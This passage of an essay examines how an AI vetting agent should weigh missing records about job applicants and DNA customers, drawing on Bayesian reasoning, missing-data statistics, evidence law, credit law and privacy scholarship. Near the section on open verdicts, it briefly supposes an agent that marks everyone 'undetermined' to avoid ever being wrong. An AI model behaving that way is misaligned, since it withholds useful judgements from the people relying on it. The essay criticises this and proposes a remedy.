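Where the law allows, the company can ask for an official criminal-record certificate, which is more reliable if the issuing authority matches people by fingerprint. It can ask Moreira for the employment history. FATF reminds banks that, unlike the police, they can ask the customer, and tells them to do so before relying on outside providers.

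## The view that absence counts only as far as a record was to be expected

On this view, a vetting agent should ask, for every missing record, how likely it was to find nothing if a suspicion about the person were true, and how likely if the suspicion were false. The absence should count only as far as the two answers differ. If a railway timetable doesn't list Oxford, the train almost certainly won't stop there, but the company learns very little from finding no newspaper mention of Daniela Moreira, because newspapers hardly ever write about bookkeepers.

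A thin record can therefore be a warning, a reassurance or nearly worthless as evidence, depending on what is missing and who the person is. An officer who suspects every applicant without an online presence decides what the absence means before considering the individual case, and so does a bank that clears every customer without bad press.

### An argument that is sometimes sound

Scientists routinely argue from negative evidence, as Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) point out in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* They argue, for instance, that a drug is safe because no one has found any side effects. That argument is stronger if somebody ran trials that would probably have revealed a side effect. Logic textbooks list the "argument from ignorance" as a fallacy, usually with the example that ghosts exist because nobody has proven that they don't. Oaksford and Hahn (2004)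 concluded in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* that the textbook examples are merely weak arguments.

How much a reader can conclude from a gap depends on how complete the source is, which Hahn and colleagues call its epistemic closure. They imagine someone organising a staff picnic who reports that a colleague, Smith, "hasn't said that he's not coming". This means nothing if nobody has replied yet, but confidence that Smith is coming should rise with the number of replies, and if everyone has replied, he is coming.

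A vetting agent uses both kinds of source. A professional body's register of chartered accountants is nearly complete, so if Moreira claimed to be a chartered accountant and her name wasn't on it under any spelling, the company would have good reason to doubt her. No such register exists for bookkeepers' careers. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tests language models on this difference by asking them to decide whether an absence supports a negative answer or leaves the matter unknown. One version of the prompt omits the rule for deciding, to show how a model treats missing evidence by default.

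People seem to make roughly this distinction without training. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, asked 95 students to rate James, an invented school-leaver who had applied to study mathematics. A reference then described him as punctual and smartly dressed. The ratings fell when his maths teacher had written it, and one student explained that the teacher "left out lots of information about his ability". The ratings did not reliably change when the writer was a tutor who saw James once a term. The same remark from the teacher raised the ratings if it came after praise for his mathematics.

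The wholesaler's staff page lists Moreira's job title without praising her, but it presumably does the same for all staff. Nobody would expect it to assess her honesty. An agent that marked her down for the omission would be treating the page as a reference from her manager.

### The rule in odds form

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Write T for "the person has the trait" and N for "the search found nothing". P(T | N) is then the probability that the person has the trait, given that the search found nothing. The theorem gives one equation for people with the trait and one for people without it:

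> P(T | N) = P(N | T) × P(T) ÷ P(N)
>
> P(not T | N) = P(N | not T) × P(not T) ÷ P(N)

Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(N), which is hard to estimate, and leaves the odds form:

> P(T | N) ÷ P(not T | N) = [P(T) ÷ P(not T)] × [P(N | T) ÷ P(N | not T)]

The left side is the odds of the trait after the empty search. The first bracket is the odds before the search, which come from the base rate. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio. If people with and without the trait are equally likely to produce an empty search, the ratio is 1 and the agent's belief should not change. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of the trait, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

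When the agent is looking for reports of the trait itself, such as fraud, P(N | T) is 1 minus the search sensitivity. P(N | not T) is 1 minus the false-report rate, which is the share of honest people for whom the search still returns a fraud report, usually one about a namesake. As long as the search finds reports on fraudsters more often than on honest people, an empty result lowers the probability of fraud at least slightly. Strictly speaking, absence of evidence is therefore evidence of absence, contrary to the popular motto, though it is often too weak to matter. Palaeontologists seldom conclude that a species never existed because nobody has found its fossil, since so few animals leave one. Archaeologists who dig a site carefully and find no pottery can be much more confident that nobody settled there.

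### Searching for fraud and finding none

Suppose 2% of applicants have committed fraud and the false-report rate is 1%. These figures and all others in the worked examples are illustrative. Among 10,000 applicants, 200 are fraudsters and 9,800 are honest. The search wrongly returns a fraud report on 98 of the honest applicants and nothing on the other 9,702. The risk that remains after an empty search depends on how many of the 200 fraudsters the search misses.

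| Search sensitivity | Fraudsters missed | Honest applicants with an empty search | Risk after an empty search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 9,702 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 100 | 9,702 | 1.0% |
| 5% | 190 | 9,702 | 1.9% |

If a search that catches half of all fraudsters finds nothing, the risk falls from 2% to about 1.0%, which is a useful reduction. If the search catches only a twentieth of them, the risk falls only to about 1.9%, so the company learns very little. The agent would write "no concerns found" in both cases.

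The weaker search is also unreliable when it finds something. It returns reports of fraud on 10 real fraudsters and 98 honest people, so about nine in ten of those reports are wrong. A company can't avoid this problem by reading only the reports of fraud and ignoring the empty results.

Repeating a search helps less when each search covers the same pages. Five independent searches, each with a sensitivity of 50%, would bring the risk below 0.1% if all five came back empty. But an agent that runs five differently worded queries through the same search engine searches much the same pages each time. If the first query missed a conviction because the court doesn't publish names, the other four will miss it too.

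### Searching for anyone at all

An agent may also find that an applicant has no online footprint of any kind, which could suggest an impostor using an invented identity. Suppose 1% of applicants are impostors, and 40% of impostors and 10% of genuine applicants have no footprint. The likelihood ratio is 40 ÷ 10, or 4. Of 10,000 applicants, 40 impostors and 990 genuine applicants have no footprint, so the chance that an applicant without one is an impostor is 40 in 1,030, or about 3.9%.

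The absence of a footprint almost quadruples the risk that an applicant is an impostor, and a security team would be right to take an interest. But about 96% of the applicants without a footprint are genuine. If the company rejected everyone without one, it would turn away about 25 real people for each impostor it stopped, and 60 impostors with footprints would still get through.

Suppose that impostors start building profiles, as North Korean operatives have done, and only 5% of them lack one. The ratio falls to 0.5. Five impostors and 990 genuine applicants have no footprint, so the risk for this group drops to about 0.5%, half the original figure. An instruction to treat missing profiles as suspicious, though sensible when it was written, would now direct attention towards the safer applicants, and the agent could not detect the change from its search results.

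The two examples can apply to the same person. Finding no fraud report on Moreira very slightly lowers the risk that she is a fraudster, while finding almost no trace of her may raise or lower the risk that she is an impostor. A single score for "thin record" would mix these findings, so an agent should keep a separate ratio for each suspicion.

### The argument from silence

Historians have long debated arguments from silence, which conclude that something didn't happen because a source that should have mentioned it doesn't. The philosopher Timothy McGrew built a Bayesian model of these arguments, which Milstead explains and extends in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*. In the model, the chance of finding a record depends on whether the writer would have noticed the event if it happened, whether the writer would have recorded it after noticing it, and whether the record would have survived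 and reached today's historians.

The three probabilities multiply, so the argument weakens quickly as they fall. Suppose a historian starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the event didn't happen. If each of the three probabilities is 90%, silence raises that chance to 79%. If each is 67%, silence raises it only to 59%. Each step still sounds likely on its own, which may be why people overrate such arguments.

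The earlier invented example of 100 thieving bookkeepers has the same structure. Four steps lay between a theft and a report of it in the agent's results, the last being the agent's own search. Only 8 of the 100 thieves were reported in those results, so the search sensitivity was 8%. With a false-report rate of 1%, an empty search would lower the risk of theft from the base rate of 2% to about 1.9%. Even a perfect search engine would improve only the last step, raising the sensitivity to just 10%.

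Milstead applies the model to a Victorian dispute about the Gospels. Walter Cassels argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John, because the later historian Eusebius never reports that Papias mentioned them. J. B. Lightfoot, one of his critics, objected that this relied on two silences. Even if Papias knew these Gospels, modern readers would learn of it this way only if he noticed and recorded the fact in a text that survived for Eusebius to read, and Eusebius then noticed and recorded it in a text that survived to the present. If each of these six steps had a 60% chance, Eusebius's silence would raise the probability that Papias did not know the Gospels from 50% to only about 51%.

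An agent that relies on a summary has the same problem. A lawsuit against Moreira would appear in a data vendor's report only if a court had recorded it and made it available, and the vendor had collected it, matched it to her and decided to include it. An agent can easily mistake the absence of lawsuits in the report for their absence in court records.

Some philosophers think this view is too strict. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects that scientists who study the distant past appeal to missing evidence even when they had little reason to expect any. Brewer thinks they are justified because the gap lets them investigate related hypotheses. For example, a geologist might ask whether erosion could have removed the evidence.

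This is a good defence of curiosity, and a recruiter can use it. The eight or nine years missing from Moreira's career are a reason to ask where she worked. But a geologist can pursue a weak suspicion about a rock without harming it, whereas an agent that reports a weak suspicion about a person may keep them from getting a job. The agent can use an absence to choose its next question while barely changing its estimate of the risk.

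### Why the record is missing

Statisticians meet the same problem when people skip a survey question or drop out of a medical trial. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when they may ignore the process that caused the gaps. The main condition is that the data are "missing at random", which means, roughly, that once the statistician accounts for the observed data, the chance that a value is missing doesn't depend on what that value would have been. Despite the name, the gaps needn't be haphazard.

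An agent might find no record of how Moreira, a bookkeeper, left her last job. Older bookkeepers might have fewer traces online than younger ones. If bookkeepers of the same age are equally likely to have no record whether they left honestly or after a theft, the data are missing at random. An agent that knows Moreira's age can then ignore the gap, because the likelihood ratio within her age group is 1.

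The data are not missing at random if the gap depends on what the record would have contained. Someone dismissed for theft might delete her profile, or her employer might agree to keep quiet, which would support the suspicious view of thin records. But newspapers report thefts and ignore honest bookkeeping, so an honest person may lack a record because she was honest, which would support the view that an empty search clears her. Both processes probably operate at once, and the ratio depends on which is stronger.

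An agent rarely knows which kind of gap it faces, because it needs the missing records to tell. It has only one applicant to judge and can't compare the missing records of honest and dishonest people. Even researchers with large datasets have trouble with this. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) found in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that their field had used the term inconsistently.

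A company could learn more than its agent can. It could phone the former employers of a random sample of applicants, some with thin records and some with full ones, and compare their answers. This would at least replace a guess about its own applicants with a rough measurement, although former employers may hide things from callers too.

### When courts allow a jury to assume the worst

In *Graves v. United States* (1893), the U.S. Supreme Court stated the general rule on missing witnesses. If it is "peculiarly within" a party's power to produce a witness who could clear up what happened, and the party doesn't, the jury may presume that the testimony would have been unfavourable. The court then explained why the rule did not apply to Graves.

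Prosecutors said that Graves had murdered a man he was travelling with in the Indian Territory. Witnesses had seen the two men with a woman and two small children. Graves said he had been a hundred miles away. His wife was in town during the trial but stayed out of the courtroom. The prosecutor told the jury that she should have sat beside her husband so that the witnesses could see whether she was the woman. But the law at the time barred a wife from testifying for or against her husband, and Graves had no duty to bring her into court for the witnesses to see. The court reversed his conviction.

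One justice dissented. He accepted that the wife might have been ill or estranged from her husband, but thought the jury could still weigh her absence as a "suggestive fact". The Bayesian account gives him some support, since a guilty man has more reason than an innocent one to keep his wife away. But the majority also required that the person have had an obligation to produce the evidence. An agent can therefore estimate the likelihood ratio correctly and still draw an inference that the majority would not allow.

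New York Courts' *6.10.1 Missing Witness* sets out the state's current conditions for drawing an inference from a witness's absence. The witness must be available, know about an issue that matters to the case, and have a relationship with the party that would lead a court to expect helpful testimony. The party can defeat the inference by showing, for example, that the witness has died or would only repeat what others have said, but merely asserting that the witness is unavailable isn't enough.

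Even when all the conditions hold, the jury may conclude only that the witness would not have supported that party's account. It may not speculate about what the witness would have said, or use the witness's absence to fill gaps in the other side's case. The other side must also ask for the inference as soon as practicable, which can leave the party time to call the witness.

Federal courts apply the idea to the government too. The Ninth Circuit's jury instruction *4.13 Deported Material Witness* covers cases in which the government deports someone knowing that the person would have testified for the defence. The jury may then infer that the testimony would have favoured the defendant, though the judges caution that the instruction is appropriate only in limited circumstances.

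Most of what a vetting agent fails to find would not meet New York's conditions. Moreira doesn't control the wholesaler's website, the newspapers or the court's publishing policy, and nobody expects a bookkeeper to keep a public profile. If the company asks her for payslips, though, and she refuses without a reason, it may infer that they would not have confirmed her employment, but not that she stole anything.

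These rules govern trials, in which the accused knows the charge and has a chance to answer it. An applicant whom an agent has secretly researched usually has neither that knowledge nor that chance, so the agent has reason to be more cautious than a jury.

### Where the numbers come from

The company has no likelihood ratio for bookkeepers whose only online record is a staff page. An agent that applies the rule will have to guess most of the inputs, and a language model can produce a plausible figure for any of them. A recruiter who reads "impostor risk 3.9%" may reasonably think that somebody measured it.

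John Lange raised this difficulty about history in a 1966 article that Milstead discusses. He argued that it may be impossible to determine the probabilities for a unique historical event, or even to tell which way they point. Milstead replies that a historian can use a reasonable range, from the strongest probabilities anyone could grant to the weakest. Lange conceded that historians have to rely on hunches.

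Ranges work well for the search for theft. Suppose the agent knows only that the search's sensitivity is between 2% and 20%. If the base rate is 2%, an empty search leaves a risk between 1.6% and 2.0%. The tenfold range in sensitivity hardly affects the result, so the agent can say with some confidence that the search made little difference.

If the ratio for the missing footprint could be anything from 0.5 to 4, the risk of an impostor could be anything from 0.5% to 3.9%, compared with 1% at the start. The agent can't tell whether the absence raises or lowers the risk. It should report that, rather than pick the middle of the range and present it as a finding.

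A recruiter who refuses to estimate the ratio still assumes a value for it when making a decision. Rejecting people for a missing profile makes sense only if the ratio is well above 1, and treating an empty search as clearance makes sense only if it is close to 0. Ignoring the absence assumes that the ratio is about 1. Writing the assumption down at least lets a colleague challenge it, for example by objecting that bookkeepers don't have profiles. This seems enough to answer the complaint that the inputs are guesses, as long as the report labels them as guesses.

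### Which group a person belongs to

The choice of comparison group is harder, because every figure in the calculation depends on it. In the example above, 10% of genuine applicants had no footprint, which might be about right for programmers. If the figure for genuine bookkeepers is 60% and the other numbers stay the same, the ratio falls from 4 to about 0.67. The risk for an applicant without a footprint is then 0.7%, below the starting point of 1%, so having no footprint counts slightly in a bookkeeper's favour even though it counts against a programmer.

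Moreira is a bookkeeper, but she also belongs to an age group, lives in a particular region and may have changed her surname. Each of these could affect how much of a record an honest person leaves. A narrower group resembles her more closely, but the company will know less about it, until the group contains only Moreira and the company knows nothing. Some groupings would make the estimate more accurate but would mean judging her by her sex or ethnic origin, which employment law in many countries forbids. A later section covers research on who has a thin record.

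An agent can at least avoid the worst choice, comparing everyone with people who have extensive online records. It can also run the calculation for two or three plausible groups. If the results differ in direction, that is another reason to return a verdict of undetermined.

### When the ratio is right and the person is innocent

Even if the company knows that the ratio is 4 and that the risk for applicants without a footprint is 3.9%, better statistics won't separate the 990 genuine people in that group from the 40 impostors. The genuine applicants have done nothing wrong. They may also meet the same suspicion at every company that uses a similar agent, so applying elsewhere may not help them as it could help someone whom only one recruiter had wrongly turned away.

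The odds form gives only a degree of belief, so it can't settle whether this is fair. What the company should do also depends on how much harm or inconvenience each response causes, and to whom. Rejecting all 1,030 applicants would deny 990 genuine people a job. Inviting them to a video call with their identity documents would take each of them perhaps ten minutes and might expose most of the 40 impostors. At a risk of 3.9%, the call seems reasonable and the rejection does not. The other 60 impostors do have a footprint, though, so a company that calls only the people without one won't speak to them before hiring them.

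## The view that a thin record should leave the question open

On this view, a company should normally respond to a thin record by getting more evidence before it decides, as it does with the video call in the last example. The agent should write "not enough to judge" beside Daniela Moreira's name and list what it could not confirm, and the company should then ask her about those points.

People who take this view can accept all the arithmetic of likelihood ratios but object to stopping there, because a 3% risk estimate may rest on an extensive record or on only a base rate, and the two call for different next steps.

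### The balance of evidence and its weight

The economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the balance of evidence from its weight in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). The balance is how far the evidence favours one answer over another, which a probability can express, and the weight is how much relevant evidence there is. A new fact may raise or lower the probability, but either way, Keynes wrote, we have "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". He admitted that he was unsure how important the idea was.

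Suppose 3% of applicants for bookkeeping jobs have invented part of their employment history. The agent knows almost nothing else about Moreira, so it estimates a 3% chance that she has done so. Another hypothetical applicant, Victor Lind, has a detailed record. Three former employers have confirmed his jobs and his tax statements match, but the dates of one job are off by two months. The agent's estimate for him is also 3%.

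The philosopher James Joyce argued in *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005) that weight shows mainly in how stable a probability is when new evidence arrives. For example, if a coin has landed heads in half of ten thousand tosses, five more heads in a row will hardly change anyone's estimate for the next toss. With a coin of unknown bias, the estimate also starts at 50%, but five heads in a row should raise it to about 86% if every bias seemed equally likely at first. An estimate about Moreira is like the estimate for the second coin, because one phone call to a former employer could change it a great deal.

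If the company had to decide now, it should treat Moreira and Lind alike, since the chance of a bad outcome is the same. The weight of evidence matters when there is time to find out more. An agent should therefore report both its estimate and the evidence behind it. The reports on companies in *A Multi-Agent Orchestration Framework for Venture Capital Due Diligence* do this by marking which figures come from official filings and which from commercial databases, and by printing "Not Found" as prominently as a figure.

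### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose that hiring someone with an invented history costs the company $40,000 on average, and that rejecting an honest applicant costs it $2,000 in further recruiting. The company can phone former employers. The calls expose 80% of invented histories but also cast doubt on 10% of honest ones, perhaps because a firm has lost its files. Of 1,000 applicants like Moreira, 30 have invented something. (These figures are illustrative too.)

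| What the company does | Invented histories hired | Honest applicants rejected | Cost before any calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires everyone | 30 | 0 | $1,200,000 |
| Rejects everyone | 0 | 970 | $1,940,000 |
| Phones, and rejects anyone in doubt | 6 | 97 | $434,000 |

Phoning saves $766 per applicant compared with hiring everyone, so it is worthwhile at $50 a call. A good answer lowers Moreira's risk from 3% to 0.7%, and a bad one raises it to about 20%.

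Spending the same amount on one more check of Lind would gain the company nothing if the check could only move his risk to 2.5% or 4%. At these costs, hiring is the cheaper choice whenever the risk is below about 4.8%, so the company would hire him either way.

A thin record doesn't always justify asking a question either. If Moreira would be doing two days of filing with no access to money, an invented CV might cost the company $500. At a 3% chance, the expected loss is $15, which is less than the call would cost, so the company should hire Moreira without asking about the gap.

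The table leaves out what a rejection costs the applicant. If losing the job costs an honest person $10,000, each wrong rejection does $12,000 of harm in total. The calls raise doubts about 121 people, 97 of them honest. Rejecting all 121 would prevent $960,000 of losses but cause $1,164,000. Hiring all 121 would be better, and it would probably be better still to tell each of them what the former employer said and listen to the answer.

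### How DNA sellers ask for proof

Sellers of synthetic DNA have worked out this approach in more detail than most employers. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, by Sarah Carter, Lucas Boldrini and Tessa Alexanian, describes the customer forms of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva. The forms guide a seller's decisions whoever does the checking. A later section covers how well language models do parts of that checking.

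Every new customer gives a name, email address, phone number, shipping address, institution and website. The seller checks the name against government watchlists, makes sure the email address works and matches the institution, and looks up the shipping address on a map. Most customers can stop there, because only those who order a "sequence of concern", meaning DNA that could help someone build a dangerous biological agent, have to fill in the second form.

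The seller then checks the customer's identity more strictly, through a live call, a commercial identity service or a government-issued document. IBBIS deliberately chose methods that don't depend on a customer's ties to the life sciences, so they work for someone with no publications.

Customers must also show that they are legitimate users of the material. They can do this with a research history, a profile on their institution's website, project documents such as a grant, or a government approval such as a licence to work with a pathogen. The seller checks that the evidence is recent, matches the rest of the form and fits the sequences ordered. If a biosafety officer at the customer's institution has approved the project, the seller doesn't have to judge the planned use, which helps because customers often describe it only as "research purposes".

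An early draft required this approval from every established institution with well-documented work in the life sciences, and allowed other evidence only from new or less documented ones. Reviewers pointed out that some highly reputable laboratories, including some funded by the Institut Pasteur and the vaccine coalition CEPI, have no formal approval process. Under the draft, these laboratories would have failed for lacking a document their institutions don't issue. An agent makes the same mistake when it expects every honest applicant to have a LinkedIn profile.

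In the current version, if the seller doesn't know the institution or the customer can't supply formal approval, the seller should verify at least two of these indicators:

- the institution is an established legal entity;
- it provides biosafety oversight or training;
- it has a life-sciences mission and belongs to the scientific community;
- it holds a regulatory approval or official certification for work with biological materials.

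A small public-health laboratory with no website could pass by showing its registration and its licence. But a dishonest buyer will choose the two indicators that are easiest to fake, and registering a company is easier than obtaining a regulator's certificate. The identity check and the comparison with the sequences ordered partly make up for this weakness. Carter and colleagues propose a standard that fixes what a seller must verify but lets the accepted evidence vary by country. This seems right, provided that someone also compares how hard each kind of evidence is to forge.

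Sellers told the three researchers that legitimate scientists in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal email addresses, even when they work at a well-established university. Nobody has counted how often, but this illustrates why a mismatch should lead to a question. Under the IBBIS guidance, a customer whose email or shipping address doesn't match the institution can give a reasonable explanation. An agent that simply marked personal addresses as suspicious would give these scientists no chance to explain.

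The US Department of Health and Human Services gave similar advice in its *Companion Guide to Assist in Implementing the Recommendations of the Screening Framework* (2023). It says sellers should hold an order for a sequence of concern until they have enough evidence that the customer is legitimate. The department lists "no information can be found about the company" as a red flag, along with evasiveness and mismatched addresses. But it tells sellers to follow up on red flags, and to refuse the order and contact the FBI only if the concerns remain.

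In one of the department's invented cases, a hobbyist who belongs to no institution orders hundreds of short pieces of DNA for delivery to her home. Some of them could be joined to form part of a plum virus. The seller asks what they are for, and offers to send the harmless pieces if she can't give more details. She explains that she is developing a way to store data in DNA, and sends her research plan, several peer-reviewed articles and a newspaper clipping. The seller then ships the whole order.

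Asking resolves this case, but the hobbyist has a better record than many employed scientists. The department gives no example of a beginner who has published nothing. Such a customer could at least receive the harmless pieces.

### Missing files in US credit law

American lenders have dealt with thin records for decades, though they mostly consult standard files rather than the open web. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, includes a sample letter for turning down applicants. The letter lists "no credit file" and "limited credit experience" as possible reasons, separate from late payments and bankruptcy. A lender can therefore refuse someone for having no file without accusing them of paying late.

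The applicant is entitled to specific reasons, and the lender can't just say that the score was too low. An applicant can also ask the lender to consider information showing that the credit history is misleading. Someone with no file who learns the reason could offer years of rent receipts. If Moreira hears only that another candidate was a better fit, she won't know that a payslip might have helped.

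The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers companies that compile reports on people for lenders, employers and others. These companies must follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible. Before obtaining a report, an employer must tell the applicant in writing and get permission. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, it must provide a copy and a summary of the applicant's rights. The applicant can dispute an error, and the reporting company usually has 30 days to investigate.

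These rules would help Moreira most if an agent attributed a namesake's conviction to her, because she could see the mistake and contest it. They would help less with a missing record, because a reporting company generally doesn't have to add favourable information it never collected, and a statement such as "limited online presence" may be accurate. She would at least see the statement and could send the employer her payslips before it made a final decision.

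### Whether the Act covers AI hiring reports

In January 2026 two job applicants in California, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, whose software scores applicants for employers. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), they allege that Eightfold secretly gathered social media profiles, location data and records of people's internet activity, and used these to score each applicant's "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5. Their lawyers argue in Outten & Golden's *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* that the result is a consumer report under the Act, and that applicants had no chance to see it or correct errors.

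Eightfold denies the allegations. MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026) summarises a July brief in which the company said it makes software, doesn't compile dossiers on applicants from third-party sources and doesn't sell reports. Bussing, in *Why the Eightfold lawsuit matters and doesn't*, reads the Act much more broadly, as covering nearly all collection of data about a person for employment decisions.

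A narrow reading has some precedent. In 2015 a magistrate judge in the same federal district held that LinkedIn's reference search product did not produce consumer reports, according to Mintz's *California District Court Holds That LinkedIn's "Reference Searches" Function Is Not a Consumer Report* (2015). The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the opposite view in 2024, saying that the Act covers algorithmic employment scores. The Trump administration withdrew that guidance in 2025, but Epstein Becker Green point out that the withdrawal did not change the Act itself.

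On 4 August 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on Eightfold's motion to dismiss the case. She had not ruled by about the end of that month. She has to consider whether Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, whether its scores are consumer reports, and whether an exemption for a company's own dealings with a person applies.

Part of Eightfold's defence is that applicants chose to share the data it uses or that its customers provided it. A firm that sold reports from an agent searching the open web for information about Moreira would find it hard to argue the same. But an employer that does its own searching generally falls outside the Act, which regulates businesses that supply reports to others. Moreira might therefore have a right under the Act to see a report that the shipping company bought, but not the same findings from an agent that the company ran itself.

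### How an open verdict can become a refusal

A recruiter with five good candidates, four of them fully confirmed, has little reason to wait for the fifth. If she hires one of the four, Moreira loses the job as surely with a verdict of "undetermined" as with one of "possible concealment." The health department sets no time limit on DNA orders, so an order can also stay pending until the customer gives up.

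This is probably the most serious objection to the view, because the harm is hard to see. Nobody has rejected Moreira for a bad reason and the agent's report is correct, but the company has never got round to asking.

A deadline helps. Under Regulation B, a lender normally has 30 days to respond to a complete application. If something is missing, the lender can write to the applicant, name the missing information and set a reasonable date for supplying it, with a warning that it will otherwise stop considering the application. An employer could do the same, and promise not to fill the job in the meantime:

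> We could not confirm two of the three jobs on your CV from public sources, which is common for bookkeepers. For each of these jobs, please send a payslip, a tax statement, or the phone number of someone you worked with there by 20 November. If you have none of these, please tell us why and we will look for another way to confirm the job. We will not choose between the finalists before that date.

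Moreira can answer the message without a web presence, and if she ignores it, the company will learn more from her silence than it did from the empty search. Payslips can be forged, so the company should find a former employer's phone number itself when it can.

Even a polite request for proof takes time to answer, and the same people get such requests repeatedly. If Moreira applies to 20 companies and spends two hours on each request, she loses a full working week proving things that a candidate with a busy profile is never asked to prove. Scientists with personal email addresses face the same requests with every new DNA seller. Illness can also leave a gap in someone's record. In a separate case, against the hiring-software company Workday, a federal judge let one applicant's disability claim go ahead in June 2026. According to Epstein Becker Green, the applicant alleges that Workday's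 tools penalise employment gaps that tend to come from medical leave.

A company can spread the burden by asking all its finalists for the same documents. This takes a little more work, and the company will learn almost nothing new from Lind's payslips, but it no longer singles out people with thin records. For DNA customers, Carter and colleagues suggest an approval that one trusted body grants and every seller accepts. That would save a lot of repeated work. But it could also become one more document that some honest people don't have, so sellers would still need to accept other kinds of proof.

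Some decisions can't wait for an answer. Someone may be meeting a stranger from a dating app tonight, or a hospital may need a temporary nurse for the next shift. They need a default, which should depend on how much harm would come from wrongly trusting the person and from wrongly refusing them. The dater can meet the stranger in a busy café. The hospital can check the nursing register, which is nearly complete, and have the nurse work alongside a colleague. A DNA seller should not ship a sequence of concern to a customer it can't identify, even if the customer is in a hurry.

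The default is hardest to choose when refusing an order is also dangerous. A public-health laboratory in an outbreak may need viral DNA within days to make a diagnostic test, and it may be in a country where few institutions have much of a website. The seller can hold a video call that afternoon, check the laboratory's licence with the authority that issued it, and phone the biosafety officer on a number it found independently. The laboratory might lose a day if the seller has worked out these steps in advance, but it could lose the first weeks of the outbreak if an agent writes "undetermined" and passes the order to a queue.

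An agent can also use this verdict to avoid the risk of being wrong, since one that answers "undetermined" about everybody never accuses an honest person or clears a thief. A later section covers how to score such answers. The recruiter can guard against this by requiring the agent to say which claim is undetermined and to name the easiest evidence to get that would settle it. For example, if the agent reports that employment at the two earlier firms is undetermined and that a payslip from each would settle it, she knows what to request.

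## The view that searching people should itself be limited

The four views described so far differ on what a company should conclude after searching for Daniela Moreira, but all of them allow the search. On a fifth view, the company already goes wrong when it makes a searchable record a condition of trust. Bookkeepers did honest work for centuries without leaving records that a stranger could look up. If employers now expect such records, people have to produce them, and those who can't or would rather not will lose out, however carefully an agent words its report.

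Some people who hold this view would forbid certain searches altogether. Others would let a company search but forbid it from holding an empty result against anyone.

### How a voluntary record becomes compulsory

Privacy lawyers have mostly tried to give people more control over their own information. In *Unraveling Privacy* (2011), Peppet argued that this control offers little protection, because anyone who can disclose a record can be pressured to do so.

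Peppet's first example is a car insurer that offered drivers up to 25% off their premiums for using a driving monitor. Once enough careful drivers have accepted, the insurer can treat anyone who refuses as a bad driver and charge them accordingly. The same unravelling led the four freelance programmers to show their certificates. Peppet expected it to spread through ordinary life as verified information became easy to share.

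He also describes a company that was installing iris scanners across the Mexican city of León. Convicted criminals had to enrol, and the company expected everyone else to volunteer for the convenience. One of its executives said that once masses of people had joined, "opting out actually puts more of a flag on you". The reasoning about private accounts in the visa cables is much the same.

Job-seekers could already buy a verified criminal-record check, rental history and drug test to attach to an application. Peppet imagined a "personal prospectus" that would hold all of someone's verified records and could be shared with a click. He saw benefits in it. With one, Moreira could prove her eleven years of work, and nobody would confuse her with a namesake. But once most applicants had a prospectus, an applicant who kept hers closed would look suspicious. Even the payslips the company might request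 from Moreira are a small step in this direction. If every employer asked for payslips, a bookkeeper who had thrown hers away would start to look evasive.

The process can stop before everyone discloses. More than 700 US colleges let applicants choose whether to submit SAT scores. In a study of roughly 3,000 applicants that Peppet cites, the highest scorers submitted theirs, but some in the middle did not. Black and female applicants were more likely to withhold even respectable scores, perhaps because many of them thought the test unfair. Peppet doubted that such norms would protect information that employers or insurers value highly, so he looked to the law.

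Peppet thought that rules against asking usually fail, because people with good answers volunteer them. If the law stopped employers from asking about social media, a candidate with a polished profile would put the link on her CV, and Moreira's CV would still lack one. A rule against telling would have to forbid that link, which Peppet considered bizarre and, in the United States, unconstitutional. He had more hope for rules against using the information. For example, a 2008 US law bars health insurers from using genetic information, so a customer who keeps quiet about a test should lose nothing. Congress took more than a decade to pass it, and many people doubted that regulators could fully enforce it.

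A company could adopt a similar rule and forbid its agent to count a missing profile against anyone. The rule may be easier to apply to an agent than to a recruiter, who can't forget an empty results page. The company can leave the empty search out of the material the agent uses to reach its verdict, and keep a log to show that it did.

### People whom the data misses

Some people have no information to withhold. *Big Data and Its Exclusions* (Lerman, 2013) compares two invented people. One is a professional in Manhattan who shops, dates and travels online and pays road tolls with an electronic tag. The other lives in Camden, New Jersey, works part-time in a restaurant for cash and uses the internet only at the library. Companies can learn a great deal about the professional and almost nothing about the restaurant worker.

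Lerman pointed out that omissions from large datasets are systematic, because they depend on poverty, geography and way of life. This contradicts the common assumption among analysts that errors in a large dataset are random and cancel out. He proposed a legal principle called "data antisubordination". At a minimum, it would guarantee that the state does not treat people unequally because of their "light data footprints" when it allocates public services. He thought it should also apply to private companies to some degree.

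Lerman was writing about where shops open and how governments plan services, so his essay is only indirect evidence about vetting. In his examples, people missing from the data are ignored, whereas a vetting agent may suspect them. He proposes a "right not to be forgotten", which a company could also take as a reason to collect more data. He did not go that far, and remarked that a law compelling the collection of everyone's information in the name of equality would be strange. For someone like the man in Camden, a guarantee that his sparse record won't count against him seems more useful than a fuller record.

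### Judging one person by a group

A company that knows little about an applicant tends to ask what similar applicants are like. Some philosophers argue that this can wrong a person even when the statistics are accurate.

In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019), Rima Basu argues that moral rules apply to beliefs as well as actions, because people care what others believe about them and not only how others treat them. If a waiter concludes from a diner's race that the diner will tip badly, she thinks the waiter has wronged him, even if statistics support the conclusion and the diner does tip badly.

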